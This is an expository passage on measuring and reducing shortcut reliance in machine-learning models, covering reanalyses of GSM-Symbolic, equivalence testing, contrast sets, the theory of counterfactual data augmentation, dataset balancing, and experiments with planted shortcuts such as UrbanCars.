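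This matters for the best-known altered test of recent years, *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 variants from each template and tested 25 models, and scores fell for 22 of them. They suggested that the models were replicating steps seen in training rather than reasoning.

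One study made 50 altered test sets, each with one variant per template, and used a t-test to compare the 50 scores with the original score. This overstates the evidence for a drop because it treats the original score as exact. Gemma2-9b, for example, scored 87% on the original questions and averaged 79.1% on the altered ones. The 50 altered scores had a standard deviation of three points, so their average has a standard error of only 0.4 points, which is tiny compared with the drop of nearly eight points. But the t-test leaves out the standard error of the original score, which is 3.4 points because that score comes from only 100 questions. Adding more variants can't reduce this error.

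In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores as two separate samples. Only three of the 25 models scored significantly worse on the altered test, and one scored significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues later accepted in a reply that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but said extensive testing would add little to their main point.

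Two of the four significant results, including Llama3-8b's apparent improvement, may come from a copying error. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have exactly the same altered-test scores and standard deviations as their instruction-tuned versions, although the original scores differ by 17 and 13 points.

Ivanova and colleagues didn't have the results for individual questions, so they could not pair them. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again and fitted a mixed model to each one's answers:

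log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × altered + u.

Here "altered" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original question, and u is a separate adjustment for each template, which allows some templates to be harder than others. The coefficient β₁ then measures the effect of the alteration among questions from the same template. They estimated its uncertainty by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. Before any correction for running 20 tests, the effect was significant for eight of the 20 models, including Gemma2-9b but not Gemma-7b.

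So the matched analysis supports the original finding for more models than the unpaired one does, but still for fewer than half. Nearly all the scores fell, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to be a little easier than their variants, every model's score will tend to fall.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer, small model from Anthropic, does much better. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) sampled 1,000 GSM-Symbolic items and gave the model the original and altered versions of each. With chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the altered items. Eighteen items went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Kutakh also had the model solve the problems by writing programs. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points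 when it wrote them in one go and by 1.4 points when it wrote them step by step.

Kutakh's significance test (p = 0.096) compares the three methods with each other and doesn't test whether accuracy fell. McNemar's test on the chain-of-thought counts gives (18 − 5)² / 23 ≈ 7.3, or p ≈ 0.01 with exact probabilities. This is weaker evidence of a drop than the p-value suggests, because the items come from at most 100 templates, about ten from each, and one bad template could account for most of a 1.3-point drop. Similarly, the one-go programs failed on nine of the eleven variants of a single question about corn and cannoli, in a condition where only 31 items went from right to wrong.

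A small drop in score near the top of the scale can also be a large relative increase in errors. Haiku's error rate rose by about 60%, from 2.1% to 3.4%. GSM-Symbolic was public before Haiku's training data ended, so the model may have seen the altered items as well as the originals.

### Showing that there is no difference

When an edit preserves the label, researchers often hope the score will not change. A non-significant test does not establish that it stayed the same, because almost no difference is significant in a small study. For example, Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the answer options of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and gave both versions to eight reasoning models. On a recent test with 77 questions, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.2% with the original order and 64.9% with the shuffled one. That difference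 of nearly 12 points is not significant (p = 0.078). On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63.2% and 63.1%, respectively.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the two scores differ by a meaningful amount, and researchers need evidence to reject that assumption. They decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say two points either way, and claim equivalence only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. If 70 of 1,000 items changed from right to wrong and another 70 from wrong to right, the difference would be zero and the interval would extend 1.9 points to each side, just inside the margin. With 77 items and the same share of changes, it would extend seven points to each side.

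Ku used a margin of two points on the 1,037 questions, which come from ten older tests. Three of the eight models illustrate the range of results:

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Right only in original order | Right only when shuffled | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 42% |

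GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the equivalence test on the whole set and on each of its two sections. The two small models failed all three. For the 7B model in the table, the 90% interval runs from about −2.0 to +3.6 points, which is too wide for a claim of equivalence even though the two scores are almost the same. (The intervals may be slightly too narrow for every model, since groups of reading questions share a passage.)

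The 7B model's result changed on 30% of the questions. Ku attributes this to randomness rather than the position of the options, because about as many results changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. But a model that favoured the first option would show the same balance, because it would lose the questions where shuffling moves the right answer out of first place and gain about as many where shuffling moves it in. Ku's other results are better evidence for randomness. The models chose each letter about equally often, and when the 7B model answered each question five times without any shuffling, all five answers agreed on only 35% of the questions. For the strongest models, all five agreed on more than 90%.

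### When the altered items are worse questions

A significant drop shows that a model scores lower on the altered items, but the cause may be damage from the edits rather than the model's use of a shortcut. In the worked case, suppose the model is right 80% of the time on both versions, but 5% of the altered items are false accepts with a wrong label. When the model answers one of these correctly, the scorer marks it wrong. Its altered-test score is about 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, so the false accepts alone could account for the entire drop.

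An error that the altered item inherits from its seed does less harm to the comparison. In one GSM8K question, Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long and plants flowers that grow 12 inches wide, with 1.5 feet between them. Haiku answered about $162 in every run, which Kutakh attributes to a misunderstanding by the model. But allowing 2.5 feet per plant gives $162, while the official answer of $342 ignores the width of the flowers. The model is marked wrong on both versions, so both scores fall and the difference between them doesn't change.

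Edits can also make items harder. In a GSM-Symbolic template about a boy's toys, the original total is 62, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the same calculation gives a difference of only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template, but Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers are larger throughout the altered test.

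They measured each question's load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The toy question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, so its load is 5.1. A variant with 60, 40, 50 and 250 has a load of 7.5. When they added this measure to the mixed model, the effect of the alteration was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues' own results fit the arithmetic explanation fairly well. Scores stayed much closer to the original when they changed only the names in the questions than when they changed the numbers. They had expected arithmetic to matter little, since two of their larger models could add and subtract four-digit numbers almost perfectly.

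An arithmetic slip is an error but not evidence of a shortcut, so whether it should count against a model depends on what the test is for.

Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result from another altered test, GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the ordinary variants and 63.1% with the extra clauses.

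*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that many such clauses are ambiguous and that a sensible reader might act on them. The original items were never released, so the study had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones, which reproduced the original drop almost exactly. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be irrelevant. On these items, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. A second, more lenient check kept 36% of the items and led to the same conclusion.

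Some clauses are ambiguous, but the filter may exaggerate the problem, because a checker misled by an irrelevant clause will mark it as relevant. One rejected clause says that the goods were on sale for €12 each "last month", which doesn't affect a purchase at today's price. Some of the original failures were also plain mistakes. One question asked what Liam should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off every price. With only 117 items, a remaining drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

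Odd wording is harder to measure than large numbers. To control for it, the same editors can make equally intrusive changes that keep the answer, as hard positives do for image captions in a later section. If scores fall on those items too, the editing itself causes part of the drop. The prompt can affect scores as much as the item does. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompts on their eight models, and for five of the models the effect of the alteration was not significant with any of the four. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer when the prompt was unfamiliar, which the scoring counts as an error.

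The size of a model's score drop depends on how the altered items are filtered. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates variants of GSM8K questions with changed content, reports results under six settings of its filter. Grok 3's score fell 1.1% with no filter and 14.0% with the strictest one, while GPT-4.1's fell 2.8% and 12.2% under the same two settings.

### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues designed their altered tests with several of these problems in mind. A contrast set is a group of edits that their experts made to one test item, most of which change its correct label. The edits are small to keep the original's cues in place, so a model that relies on those cues will repeat its old answer, which is wrong if the label has changed. The experts write the edits without looking at a model's output, to avoid tailoring the test to one model's weaknesses.

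A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets every item right, including the original. Gardner and colleagues tested strong models of the time on ten datasets, among them these five:

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Altered items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judging film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Judging whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
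| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Judging statements about two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Quoref | Questions that require tracking who is who | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |

In the IMDb row, each set has one original and one edited review, with opposite labels. The two accuracies add up to 178%, so consistency could hardly have been lower than 78%, and it was about that. The model therefore got both reviews wrong in almost no pairs. In nearly all the pairs it failed, it gave both reviews the same label, as one would expect if it hadn't detected the edit.

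Consistency scores from different datasets are not comparable, because the sets differ in size. BoolQ has nearly five altered items per original, and IMDb has one. A model that gets each item right 80% of the time, independently of the others, is consistent on 64% of sets with two items but 26% of sets with six.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether the altered items were harder by having team members answer at least 100 original and 100 altered items from each of four datasets, excluding items they had written themselves. On IMDb they scored 94.3% on the original items and 93.9% on the altered ones, so difficulty explains very little of the model's 9.6-point drop. On Quoref their score fell by 6.8 points, from 95.2% to 88.4%, while the model's fell by 15.1. Harder or less clear questions might therefore account for perhaps half of the model's drop on Quoref, although Gardner and colleagues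 call human performance comparable on the two versions.

The clearest case is a grammar test. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase attaches to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it attaches to "demanded". A parser that got 95.7% of attachments right on a standard benchmark got both sentences right in only 17.3% of such pairs, although each phrase had just two plausible attachments. It almost always chose the same attachment when the words before the phrase were the same. An ordinary test would probably have missed this, because the same words rarely appear twice with different attachments.

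The practical reason to alter the test instead of the training data is that a test can be small. For most of the ten datasets, an expert needed one to three minutes per edit, so 1,000 items took between 17 and 50 hours. A test of 1,000 items is enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 2.5 points. As training data, they would increase the size of SNLI by less than 0.2%.

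## What simple mathematical models predict

Simple mathematical models can show when training on altered examples makes a model rely on the core feature instead of a shortcut. Their designers decide which features exist and how strongly each one predicts the label, so they can calculate exactly what training will produce. However, these calculations require assumptions that no real dataset meets.

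Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a model in which every feature is a number. In its smallest version, the label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The core feature c equals y plus random noise, and the shortcut s equals y plus some other random noise, both with a variance of 1. The predictor is a weighted sum, a·c + b·s, and training picks the weights that bring this sum closest to y (by least squares). With E for the average over the training data, the best weights satisfy

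a·E[c²] + b·E[cs] = E[cy]
a·E[cs] + b·E[s²] = E[sy].

Here E[c²] and E[s²] are 2 and the other averages are 1, so a and b are both 1/3. Training gives the two features equal weight because they have the same statistics in this dataset.

Suppose an editor makes a counterfactual from every example. The ideal edit subtracts 2y from the core feature, which moves it from a typical value for one label to a typical value for the other, then reverses the label and leaves the shortcut unchanged. A positive example with c = 1.3 and s = 0.9 gets a negative copy with c = −0.7 and s = 0.9. Across originals and copies, each value of the shortcut occurs once with each label, so E[sy] is zero. E[cs] is also zero, because the edit reverses the relation between the two features. The equations become 2a = 1 and 2b = 0. The shortcut gets no weight, so the predictor is the same as one trained on the core feature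 alone.

Editors can remove a shortcut without knowing what it is. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from film reviews, where a simple classifier had learned to treat "horror" as a strongly negative word. Editors who turn a negative horror review into a positive one have no reason to delete "horror", so the word ends up equally common in positive and negative reviews.

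### When editors leave out a core feature

This result requires the editors to change every core feature. In one of Joshi and He's examples, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all the editors change the verb, number words will be equally common with both labels, and training will give them no weight, as if they were a shortcut. The model then fails on items where the number matters.

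Joshi and He's model lets us check whether this can be worse than no augmentation. They split the core features into an edited and an unedited part and measure the strength of each by the squared norm of its mean. The core features have a total strength of 1, of which m is edited, and the shortcut also has a strength of 1. At test time the shortcut no longer carries information about the label. They define a predictor's error as its average squared distance from the shortcut-free predictor. Ordinary training gives a predictor with an error of 1/6.

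Joshi and He conclude that augmentation does worse than this whenever m is below about 0.767. But the last step of their proof treats the edited and unedited core features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both follow the label. With that correlation included, the error after incomplete edits is

(1 − m) / (2(1 + m)),

and the threshold is 0.5. At m = 0.5, their formula gives an error of 1/3, twice that of ordinary training, while the corrected one gives 1/6, a tie. Their qualitative point survives. At m = 0.25 the error is 0.3, nearly twice that of ordinary training. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the problem "myopia". They compare the directions of the predictors' weights instead of their errors, and with the same strengths their formulas also break even at one half.

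The same model gives accuracies, which are easier to interpret:

| Training | Original test | Test where the shortcut is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 92% | 76% |
| All core features edited | 84% | 84% |
| Half of the core strength edited | 76% | 76% |
| A quarter edited | 69% | 69% |

With half of the core strength edited, the model loses 16 points on the original test and gains nothing on the other test. Incomplete edits are more worthwhile when the shortcut is stronger. If the shortcut is S times as strong as the core features together, the break-even share is 1/(1 + S). To break even, editors need to cover only a fifth of the core strength against a shortcut four times as strong, but four fifths against one a quarter as strong. Incomplete edits also help more if the shortcut reverses at test time instead of becoming uninformative. With a reversed shortcut of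 strength 1, ordinary training would score 50%, and even very incomplete edits would improve on that.

Fan and colleagues suggest that this explains why augmentation has worked better for sentiment analysis than for natural language inference. A film review has relatively few kinds of core feature, so editors are likely to change most of them. An inference item can depend on a verb, a number, a negation or a place, and one small edit usually changes only one.

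### When the core feature is hard to read

Joshi and He's predictor uses the shortcut because the core feature alone doesn't determine the label. Kaushik and colleagues describe another way a predictor can come to rely on a shortcut. In their model, a hidden common cause influences both the core feature and the shortcut, but only the core feature influences the label. If the training data record the core feature exactly, the shortcut gets a weight of zero even though it is correlated with the label, because it adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides.

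This changes when there is measurement noise on the core feature. If every coefficient and every other variance in the model is 1, and the noise has variance v, the weights are

core: 3 / (3 + 2v), shortcut: v / (3 + 2v).

Without noise on the core feature, the weights on the core feature and the shortcut are 1 and 0. At v = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the noise grows they approach 0 and 0.5. Noise on the shortcut has the opposite effect. If v is 1 and the shortcut gets the same amount of noise, the shortcut's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.125 and the core feature's weight rises slightly.

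Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect internal representation of a film review has an effect similar to measurement error. The word "horror" is easy to detect, while the meaning of a long, hedged sentence isn't, so the network relies on the word. In the mathematical model, counterfactuals help even when the core feature stays noisy, because they remove the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

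According to this analysis, if the words that editors change correspond to the core feature, replacing them with random words in the training data should push a model towards shortcuts and lower its score more on an outside test than on the original one. Replacing the other words should do relatively little harm on the outside test. Kaushik and colleagues tried this with 1,700 film reviews. A linear classifier scored 87.8% on other film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews of businesses. Replacing all the edited words lowered its score by about 11 points on the film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp, where it was then barely better than guessing. The remaining words therefore still contained plenty of information about which films people liked, but almost none of it helped on the Yelp reviews. Replacing all the other words instead lowered the classifier's score by about 10 points on film reviews and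 raised it by 1.5 on Yelp.

BERT fitted the prediction less well. Its score on Yelp fell by 13.6 points when the researchers replaced the unedited words, though this was still less than half of the 31.4 points it lost when they replaced the edited ones. The pattern also did not appear when the researchers chose the words to replace automatically, using the model's attention or its sensitivity to each word. The comparison is weaker for natural language inference because the researchers kept only pairs with at least ten marked words. Many of these pairs had more marked than unmarked words, so replacing all the marked ones destroyed more of the text.

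Kaushik and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size for sentiment. They trained four kinds of classifier on either 1,700 reviews plus their human-edited versions or 3,400 ordinary reviews. All four classifiers did better with the edited data on all three outside tests, by 1.7 to 10.2 points. This is good evidence that the edits themselves helped, at least for sentiment. The researchers make only modest claims about how much of this their model explains. They also point out that some shortcuts carry over to new data. If book reviewers like a certain genre, audiobook reviewers may well like it too, and ignoring genre will then not help a model.

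### Edits that guess the context

Label-preserving edits can be incomplete too. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that has to judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers use a positive tone if they like the product and a negative one if they don't. The rest are sarcastic, and sound positive about products they dislike and neutral about products they like.

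An editor is given a helpful review with a positive tone and asked to rewrite it as if the reviewer had felt the opposite. The editor guesses that the reviewer liked the product, which is right 90% of the time, and writes a helpful review with a negative tone. If the reviewer was sarcastic, the rewrite should have had a neutral tone, but an editor who always makes the likelier guess will never write that version. Training then teaches the model to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but doesn't teach it to treat neutral reviews the same way.

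In this example, the gap closes once the seeds include some neutral reviews. Only a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product writes a neutral review, so the editor guesses correctly and produces a positive version, which links neutral reviews to the others. But neutral reviews make up only 5% of the data, so a small set of seeds could miss them. Mouli and colleagues also construct a linear case in which guessing leaves a gap even when every possible input serves as a seed. They recommend showing editors all the likely contexts, or drawing one at random in proportion to its probability. They report no experiments, so it is unknown how often real editors make this mistake.

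### Several shortcuts at once

Real datasets have many shortcuts, and the edits break only some of them. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) models what happens to the others. In this model, the core feature and each shortcut point to either the right label or the wrong one, independently of each other given the label. A feature that is right with probability q has a strength equal to its log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)). The strength is 0 for a feature that is right half the time, 1 for one that is right 73% of the time, and 2.2 for one that is right 90% of the time. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each feature a weight equal to its strength.

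Alavi sorts examples into groups by which shortcuts point to the wrong label, and assumes that the core feature points to the right one. Each group has a margin:

margin = core strength + strengths of the shortcuts that agree with the label − strengths of those that disagree.

The model gets a group right if the margin for that group is above zero. An edit breaks a shortcut by replacing its value with a random one while the label stays the same. A broken shortcut has a strength of 0, so it drops out of the sum.

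In the earlier example of sorting waterbirds from landbirds, suppose that the bird's shape has a strength of 1, the background 1.5 and the photographer's signature 1.

| Group | No edits | Signature broken | Background broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree with the label | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the signature misleads | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the background misleads | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
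| Both mislead | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Breaking the signature raises the worst margin from −1.5 to −0.5. The classifier still gets the worst group wrong, and it now also gets the group where only the background is misleading wrong, because shape alone cannot outweigh the background as shape and signature did together. Breaking the background instead leaves two groups with margins of exactly zero, which Alavi counts as errors.

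The weight on the background is 1.5 both before and after the signature edits, yet afterwards every decision follows the background, because 1.5 is more than 1. So when models appear to "move to other cues", they may rely entirely on another shortcut without having learned it any more strongly. Accuracy on the original test falls from 86% to 82%, a small loss that someone might take as a sign that the model had given up its shortcuts.

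Alavi proves that breaking more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined. Augmentation therefore doesn't have to break every shortcut, and starting with the strongest means breaking the fewest.

These results assume that every training example is edited. Researchers usually add the edited examples to the originals, so a randomised shortcut keeps some of its strength. If the shortcut was right 90% of the time and half of the training data is edited, it is still right 70% of the time, and its strength falls from 2.2 to 0.85 instead of to zero. In Alavi's simulations with half-edited data, only 35% of the groups that should have got worse did. When the originals are kept, always reversing the shortcut in the edited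 copies works better than randomising it, because the copies then exactly cancel the originals.

### How many false accepts training can tolerate

A false accept in this model is an edit that changes the core feature as well as the shortcut, for instance by repainting the duck along with the lake, so that the core feature points to the wrong label. Suppose that the core feature is right with probability p in the original data and that a share δ of the accepted edits are false accepts of this kind. The core feature is then right with probability

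p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1),

so false accepts weaken it. To get every group right, it still has to outweigh all the shortcuts that remain. This gives the highest tolerable share of false accepts:

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

R is the sum of the strengths of the unbroken shortcuts, and σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)) converts that sum back into a probability. If only one shortcut is unbroken, σ(R) is how often that shortcut is right.

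When p = 0.95, the tolerance is 50% if no shortcuts remain, because R is 0 and σ(R) is 0.5. It falls to (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.90, or about 5.6%, if one shortcut that is right 90% of the time remains, and to about 1% if two remain that are each right 80% of the time. If two remain that are each right 90% of the time, they outweigh the core feature even if the checker makes no mistakes.

In an earlier example, 2.3% of the edits the checker accepted were bad when a tenth of the proposed edits were bad, and 8.3% when three tenths were. The formula predicts that, with one 90% shortcut left, the first rate would be harmless and the second harmful. It also assumes that false accepts occur independently of the shortcuts, so if the checker shares the trained model's shortcuts, its errors would probably do more damage than the formula predicts.

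Unequal classes reduce the tolerance because the model starts biased towards the more common label. With p = 0.95, no remaining shortcuts and a minority class of 21%, the tolerance drops from 50% to about 18%. Alavi added this correction after image experiments failed at lower error rates than the original formula predicted.

Perfectly clean data can be much more fragile. Suppose the core feature and an unbroken shortcut are both right in every original example, and training continues until the model fits everything. A single false accept then adds an example in which the shortcut is right and the core feature is wrong. Under mild conditions, training approaches a solution that gives the core feature no weight, because the shortcut alone predicts every label. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. One genuine example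 with a misleading shortcut restores some weight on the core feature, and a penalty on large weights also restores some tolerance of false accepts. Real data nearly always contain examples with misleading shortcuts, so this is mainly an argument against training until the model fits every edited example.

### What the linear models leave out

All of these calculations take the features as given, but a neural network has to learn them. It may never learn to represent the core feature if a shortcut is easier to learn, and breaking the shortcut then leaves it with little useful information for making predictions. The models also mostly assume unlimited data, so they cannot predict whether the same number of new examples would have been more useful.

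Another assumption is that each feature makes the same contribution whatever the other features are, which does not hold for language. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative, but no set of weights for the four words can produce these labels. The two pairs contain the same words, so their total scores must be equal, but the first pair would need a positive total and the second a negative one.

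### Would a fully balanced dataset be better?

The four phrases come from *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022), which uses them to argue against trying to remove every shortcut. The paper responds to Gardner and colleagues' principle that no single word should carry information about the label.

Gardner and colleagues also worked out which edits would remove single-word cues. If an editor's changes are independent of each other and of the words involved, the edited items have no such cues when half of the edits for each word change the label. Suppose that 80% of the reviews containing "horror" are negative. If every edit reverses the label and keeps the word, 80% of the edited reviews with "horror" are positive, which is the same cue in reverse. If half of the edits reverse the label, the share is 50%. This result applies to the edited items alone. When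 researchers train on originals and edits together, always reversing the label balances the data, as in Joshi and He's derivation. Two contrast sets fit the prediction. Edits to the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no cues remained. Edits to IMDb reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals. Gardner and colleagues treat the result as a guideline because no human editor meets the independence assumptions.

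Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing single words is not enough. Each word in the four phrases occurs once with each label, yet a model can get all four right by memorising the pairs. It will then misjudge "not very good" and have to guess at "good". Balancing the pairs as well would fix that, but "not good" would then have to be positive as often as negative. If every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, a model can learn nothing from the data that predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough of the signal.

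They doubt that it would be desirable anyway. Texts leave most of their context unstated, and readers fill the gaps with defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. When someone asks who the US president is, they normally mean the current one, not the one in 2019 or in a television series. A dataset in which gifts please people only half the time would keep a model from learning the default.

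But defaults can also mislead. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could begin a positive or a negative review. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise". They would prefer a model that has defaults but can detect when it is relying on one, so that it can decline to answer in such cases. They accept that partial balancing removes some shortcuts and improves generalization, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, where the default itself is unwanted. Their argument is therefore much stronger against the ideal of a completely balanced dataset than against the edits described so far, which balance only a few cues. A language model also learns most of its defaults from general text before it is trained on any labelled dataset,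 so a balanced dataset might teach it to ignore a default in one task without erasing that default.

In the concurrent paper *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) agrees that complete balance is unrealistic but draws a different conclusion. The paper uses a small grammar for sentences like "The pizza was delicious", with a topic, a verb that may be negated and an adjective. For no part to predict the sentiment by itself, people would have to like all topics equally and use negation in exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones, writing "isn't disappointing" as often as "is delicious". Correlations between words and labels are therefore normal and can arise without any bias in how people wrote the data.

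Even in the perfectly balanced version, replacing the adjective with its opposite reverses the sentiment, so a word can matter without predicting anything by itself. Eisenstein recommends focusing on cues that are spurious in the causal sense, such as "pizza" in reviews by people who happen to like pizza, though identifying them requires knowledge of the task.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) quantifies this distinction with two probabilities for a given feature and label. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example with both changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the given label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" in an inference example is often necessary for a contradiction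 but rarely sufficient.

Balancing is a good fix for irrelevant features such as the director's name. Once famous directors are equally common in good and bad reviews, the name doesn't help a model predict the sentiment, so accuracy should be the same with and without it. For "not", Joshi and colleagues found that accuracy still differed with and without the word after balancing. A model needs the word and has to learn how it combines with the rest of the sentence, and balanced counts don't provide that information. When the researchers removed such necessary features from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped considerably.

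Necessary features also make altered tests harder to interpret. If the cue has to stay in place while the label changes, something else in the sentence must change, and that change may cause the model's errors instead. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied sources than SNLI, and tested it on items where the premise contains most or all of the hypothesis's words but does not entail it. The model got 93.6% of such items right when they came from MNLI, but 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on shared words. The HANS items depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers", so unfamiliar grammar, rather than the shortcut, probably explains part of the gap.

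## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by planting the shortcuts themselves. For example, they can paste the same bird onto a photo of a lake and a photo of a forest, so that only the background differs between the two test images. They also know how often each planted cue agrees with the label, and they can test a model on every combination of cues to measure whether it starts relying on one cue when it stops relying on another.

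### Two shortcuts in one picture

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars. Each picture has a car in the centre, a background scene and an object to the right of the car. The model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, the background fits the car 95% of the time (alleys for urban cars, forest roads for country cars), and so does the object (such as a fireplug or a cow). The two cues are independent within each class, so both fit in 90.25% of the pictures and only one fits in 9.5%. Neither fits in the remaining 0.25%, so both cues are misleading in only about ten of the 4,000 training pictures per class.

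The accuracy column below is for a test set with the same proportions as the training data. The other columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues mislead.

| Training method | Accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| CF+F Aug | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
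| EIIL, one pass | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, labels for both cues | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With ordinary training, the drop in accuracy when both cues mislead is far larger than the sum of the drops when only one does. This fits the additive rule from the previous section, since the car's shape can outweigh either cue alone but not both at once.

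Several remedies narrowed one gap and widened the other. EIIL uses a briefly trained model to guess which pictures go against a shortcut, then trains the final model to do well on those too. When the brief training lasted one pass through the data, EIIL cut the background gap from 15 to 4 points but more than doubled the object gap. With two passes, it narrowed the object gap and widened the background gap. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which a network learns the cues. After one pass, the briefly trained model's answers matched the background in 83% of validation pictures and the object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The shortcut that EIIL detects therefore depends on when the brief training stops.

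Labelling the cues doesn't prevent the problem if some cues are left unlabelled. GroupDRO gives extra weight in training to whichever group has the highest error. With labels for the background alone, it cut the background gap to 4 points but raised the object gap to 27. With labels for both cues, it narrowed both gaps, but ordinary accuracy fell by six points. Another method discards pictures until all the labelled groups are the same size. With labels for the object alone, it widened the background gap to 60 points. But it also discarded about nine tenths of the training data, because only 200 pictures per class have an object that doesn't fit. A network trained on so little data may rely more on an easy cue for that reason alone.

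Some of the reported shifts are too small to mean much. Li and colleagues say that CF+F Aug, which edits the cues in the training pictures, amplifies the background shortcut. But its background gap was only 0.7 points larger than with ordinary training, and the ordinary gap itself varied between 14.6 and 15.4 points when they changed only the rule for stopping training.

Alavi later rebuilt UrbanCars and confirmed the trade-off for JTT, a method that gives extra weight to pictures a briefly trained model gets wrong. With JTT, the background gap fell from 8.3 to 1.2 points, while the object gap rose from 10.1 to 16.4. But EIIL left the object gap at 10.1, so whether a method shifts a model to the other cue seems to depend on details of the training.

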